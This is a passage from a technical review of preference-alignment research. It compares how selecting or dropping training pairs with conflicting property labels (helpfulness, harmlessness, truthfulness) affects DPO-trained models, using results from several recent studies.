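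Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest preference divergence, the correction term in their DFPO loss, and train on them with ordinary DPO. They keep 30% of the pairs from UltraFeedback and 50% of those from HelpSteer. The divergence is minus the sum of the chosen response's predicted leads on the other properties, so it is lowest when those properties all clearly favour that response. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 30% of the labels, predicts the leads, using a different system prompt for each property.

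Suppose one response in a pair is labelled more truthful. If it also leads by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 on the other three properties, the divergence is −2.2, and the rule will almost certainly keep the pair. If the leads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the divergence is only −0.3, and the rule may drop the pair even though no property conflicts with the label.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this selection minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the DFPO loss. This doesn't guarantee that the selection minimises the loss itself.

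Without the reward model's length correction, the rule would mostly keep pairs in which the chosen response is much longer. Zhang and colleagues begin the correction by balancing the training data. They divide the pairs into those in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one (a share $f^+$) and those in which it is shorter (a share $f^-$), then sample the two groups in proportion to $e^{f^+/\tau}$ and $e^{f^-/\tau}$. With $\tau$ at 1, a split of 70 to 30 becomes about 60 to 40, and a larger $\tau$ brings it closer to equal.

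They also include a length penalty in the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \rho\,\Delta \mathrm{len}\big)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's lead in reward, $\Delta \mathrm{len}$ is how much longer it is, and $\rho$ is 0.001. The predicted lead is the whole expression inside $\sigma$. A sufficiently flexible reward model could cancel the penalty by giving longer responses higher rewards, so the penalty probably works only because training is brief. The penalty still seems to help. For Qwen on UltraFeedback, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.001 increased the final model's plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.70% to 13.81%. Raising $\rho$ further to 0.1 lowered the win rate to 11.85%.

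The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Zhang and colleagues simulated all the labels from existing scores.

| Training pairs | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.14% | 9.97% | 15.60% | 10.63% |
| Random subset | 19.56% | 8.50% | 16.03% | 10.69% |
| Subset chosen with one reward model for all labels | 23.34% | 10.46% | 18.06% | 10.98% |
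| Most agreement, according to the original scores | 25.38% | 12.41% | 17.03% | 12.73% |
| Most agreement, according to predicted leads | 26.11% | 12.13% | 22.17% | 12.98% |

In every column, selecting pairs by predicted agreement did better than using all the data. On UltraFeedback, the gains of 5.0 and 6.6 points are too large to be explained by sampling error in the test alone. Selecting UltraFeedback pairs and training Llama on them took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on all the pairs. The gains were larger when more labels conflicted. In the version of UltraFeedback with 30% conflict, Llama's win rate was 24.71% after training on the selected pairs and 16.44% after training on all of them.

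However, at least six in seven of the dropped pairs had a label that matched the overall preference. The rule removed 70% of the UltraFeedback pairs, but only about 10% of all pairs had a label that conflicted with that preference.

Results on other subsets suggest that leaving out the pairs with the most disagreement matters more than finding those with the most agreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on the 30% of pairs with the highest divergence, its win score was 0.63, about the same as the starting model's 0.64, whereas training on all the data gave 1.08. The half with the most agreement and the middle half, which both leave out the quarter with the most disagreement, each gave 1.22, compared with 1.10 for a random half.

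On the sales scripts from Taobao Live, which an AI annotator had labelled directly, strong agreement did help. The half with the most agreement gave a win score of 1.53, compared with 1.37 for the middle half and 1.33 for all the data.

### Requiring the chosen response to win on every property

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, use a stricter test. They call a pair *reward-consistent* if the chosen response has a higher reward than the rejected one on every property. When the properties are helpfulness and harmlessness, 60% of HelpSteer2 pairs fail this test. The first version of the paper, *Reward Consistency* (2025), reported 40%, but counted only failures on harmlessness. Reward models scored the responses, so some of the failures may be scoring errors.

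Xu and colleagues prove that with MODPO and SPO, taking a second property into account never works against the first on a reward-consistent pair, because both properties push the model towards the same response. On an inconsistent pair, the second property weakens the first one's push. The proof covers only a pair's effect on its own training step, so it doesn't rule out harm to the model's answers to other prompts.

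To test the idea, they first trained a Llama 3 model to be harmless, using annotators' labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained it to be helpful, using all of their UltraFeedback pairs, only the inconsistent ones, or only the consistent ones. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to harmful requests, as judged by another language model. GPT-4o judged helpfulness by comparing responses with those of the model before either round of training.

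| Pairs in the second round | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Dropping the inconsistent pairs preserved harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small. Size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because training on only the inconsistent pairs, which are also a subset of the data, produced the highest helpfulness. Perhaps the model learned from many of these pairs to answer requests it would otherwise have refused, including harmful ones.

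One method replaces inconsistent pairs instead of just dropping them. For each prompt, a language model writes eight new responses to add to the original two. Reward models score all ten on every property, and the method considers only pairs in which one response scores higher than the other on every property. In one example, three answers to a question about marriage between siblings scored 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 for harmlessness. The first answer beats the second on both properties, so they can form a pair. The third is the most harmless but the least helpful, so it can't be paired with either.

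Pairs on which all the properties agree get rarer as properties are added. If the properties were independent, two of them would agree on which of two random responses is better half the time, but four would agree only one time in eight. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, which usually include some on which all the properties agree. Generating the responses for 10,000 prompts took 15 minutes on eight processors, and training took 40 minutes.

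In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. They started with a mix of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback and used reward models to label the new pairs.

| Training data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, ordinary DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Original pairs, MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| New pairs with the largest gap in average reward | 94.0% | 70.1% |
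| The same, but only consistent pairs | 96.3% | 77.0% |

The last two rows give the most direct comparison between averaging the properties alone and averaging them while also requiring them to agree. Requiring agreement raised helpfulness by 7 points and harmlessness by 2. But most of the improvement in harmlessness came from the new responses and their scores, not from requiring agreement.

Including a few conflicting pairs did little damage. Xu and colleagues added pairs with a slight conflict to their consistent data for the second round of training. When these pairs made up 10% of the data, the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%, while the helpfulness win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0%. At 20%, the harmless rate fell to 75.0%, and the helpfulness win rate rose by only one more point.

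### What a model loses without conflicting pairs

Vu and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs can be the most useful. They call a pair conflicting if the reward models that supply the labels score one response higher on one property and the other response higher on another. To test whether these pairs matter, they ran OGC-DPO, their method for choosing which labels to collect, with and without them. The version without conflicting pairs used the same budget for other queries.

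Excluding pairs on which the properties disagree lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The decreases were largest for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If exclusion made no difference and the nine tests were independent, the chance of nine decreases would be 1 in 512, but the tests share prompts and reward models, so they are not fully independent.

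Without the filter, conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. HelpSteer has five properties, so a pair can conflict in many ways.

OGC-DPO selects a high share of conflicting pairs because its rule favours labels that are likely to contradict the model, so this share isn't itself evidence that the pairs are useful. Suppose the method estimates an 80% chance that an annotator would prefer the first response for helpfulness and a 30% chance for harmlessness. Whatever probability the model gives that response, it will differ from at least one of these estimates by at least 25 points.

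The exclusion test is better evidence, but it has the same complication. Removing conflicting pairs also removes many of the queries that would change the model most by OGC-DPO's estimate. Vu and colleagues didn't compare this with removing queries that had similar estimates but no conflict, so the loss in reward may come partly from a poorer choice of labels.

OGC-DPO can also keep a conflicting pair without training on opposite labels, because it may request a label only for the property on which the model seems to be wrong. With conflicting pairs included, it improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness of Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, while two rival selection methods improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness.

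### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Selection by agreement | Reward consistency | OGC-DPO without conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a conflict | A label contradicts the true overall preference | The chosen response doesn't win on every property | Two properties favour different responses |
| Training | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO or SPO | A DPO loss for each property, with combined gradients |
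| Measure | Overall win rate | Harmlessness and helpfulness separately | Average reward over the properties |
| Effect of dropping pairs | Better | More harmless, less helpful | Worse |

The definitions lead to different choices about the same pair. Suppose response A is better on instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, while B is more truthful. Vu and colleagues' filter removes this pair. Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably drop a truthfulness label favouring B, but could keep a helpfulness label favouring A. Their rule therefore allows training on some conflicting pairs, usually with a label favouring the response that is better on most properties.

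Dropping a pair makes sense if the minority label is a mistake, as Zhang and colleagues assume for most conflicts, but it is riskier if the conflict is real. Detailed instructions for something dangerous can be more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, and a model that never trains on such pairs gets less guidance on what to do in these cases. This could explain why Vu and colleagues saw the largest losses on PKU-SafeRLHF. But none of these experiments measured how many conflicts were labelling errors or applied both definitions to the same data, so this explanation is untested.

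Zhang and colleagues partly tested the effect of the training method. Llama trained on all the UltraFeedback pairs with their corrected loss did about as well as Llama trained with ordinary DPO on the selected 30%. Its win rate was slightly lower (24.73% against 26.11%) and its win score slightly higher (1.25 against 1.24). A loss that accounts for the other properties can therefore recover most of the benefit of dropping pairs.

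Xu and colleagues' results support that approach less. MODPO improved both properties compared with ordinary DPO on the same original pairs, but consistent new pairs worked much better. Switching from DPO to SPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs did not change the average of the two measures, which stayed at 64.4%. With consistent new pairs, SPO reached 78.6%. Vu and colleagues tested exclusion only with combined gradients, so it isn't clear whether conflicting pairs would also have helped with ordinary DPO.

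The choice of measure could also reverse a conclusion. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, dropping inconsistent pairs raised the harmless rate by 34 points and lowered the helpfulness win rate by 29, so it would have looked like a failure on helpfulness alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the properties separately, and Vu and colleagues reported only the average reward for their exclusion test, so we can't tell how either result would look on the other study's measure.

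Another possible explanation is that selection finds pairs with a clear winner, whether or not the properties disagree on the rest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that training on pairs with large, consistent differences in reward gives better results for both reward models and DPO. Zhang and colleagues' rule also favours such pairs, because a low divergence requires large leads. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, filtering with a single reward model, which ignores differences between properties, achieved 58% of the full method's gain over a random subset for Llama and 33% for Qwen.

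Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by changing how they picked new HelpSteer2 pairs for the second round of training.

| How the pair is chosen | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest helpfulness gap, agreement not required | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Random consistent pair | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Consistent pair with the largest helpfulness gap | 84.2% | 62.9% |

Among consistent pairs, choosing the pair with the largest gap instead of a random one raised helpfulness by about 8 points and lowered harmlessness by less than 3. Requiring agreement when choosing the largest gap raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by about 7. A large gap and agreement between properties therefore both matter, but a developer who cares mainly about helpfulness would do better not to require agreement.
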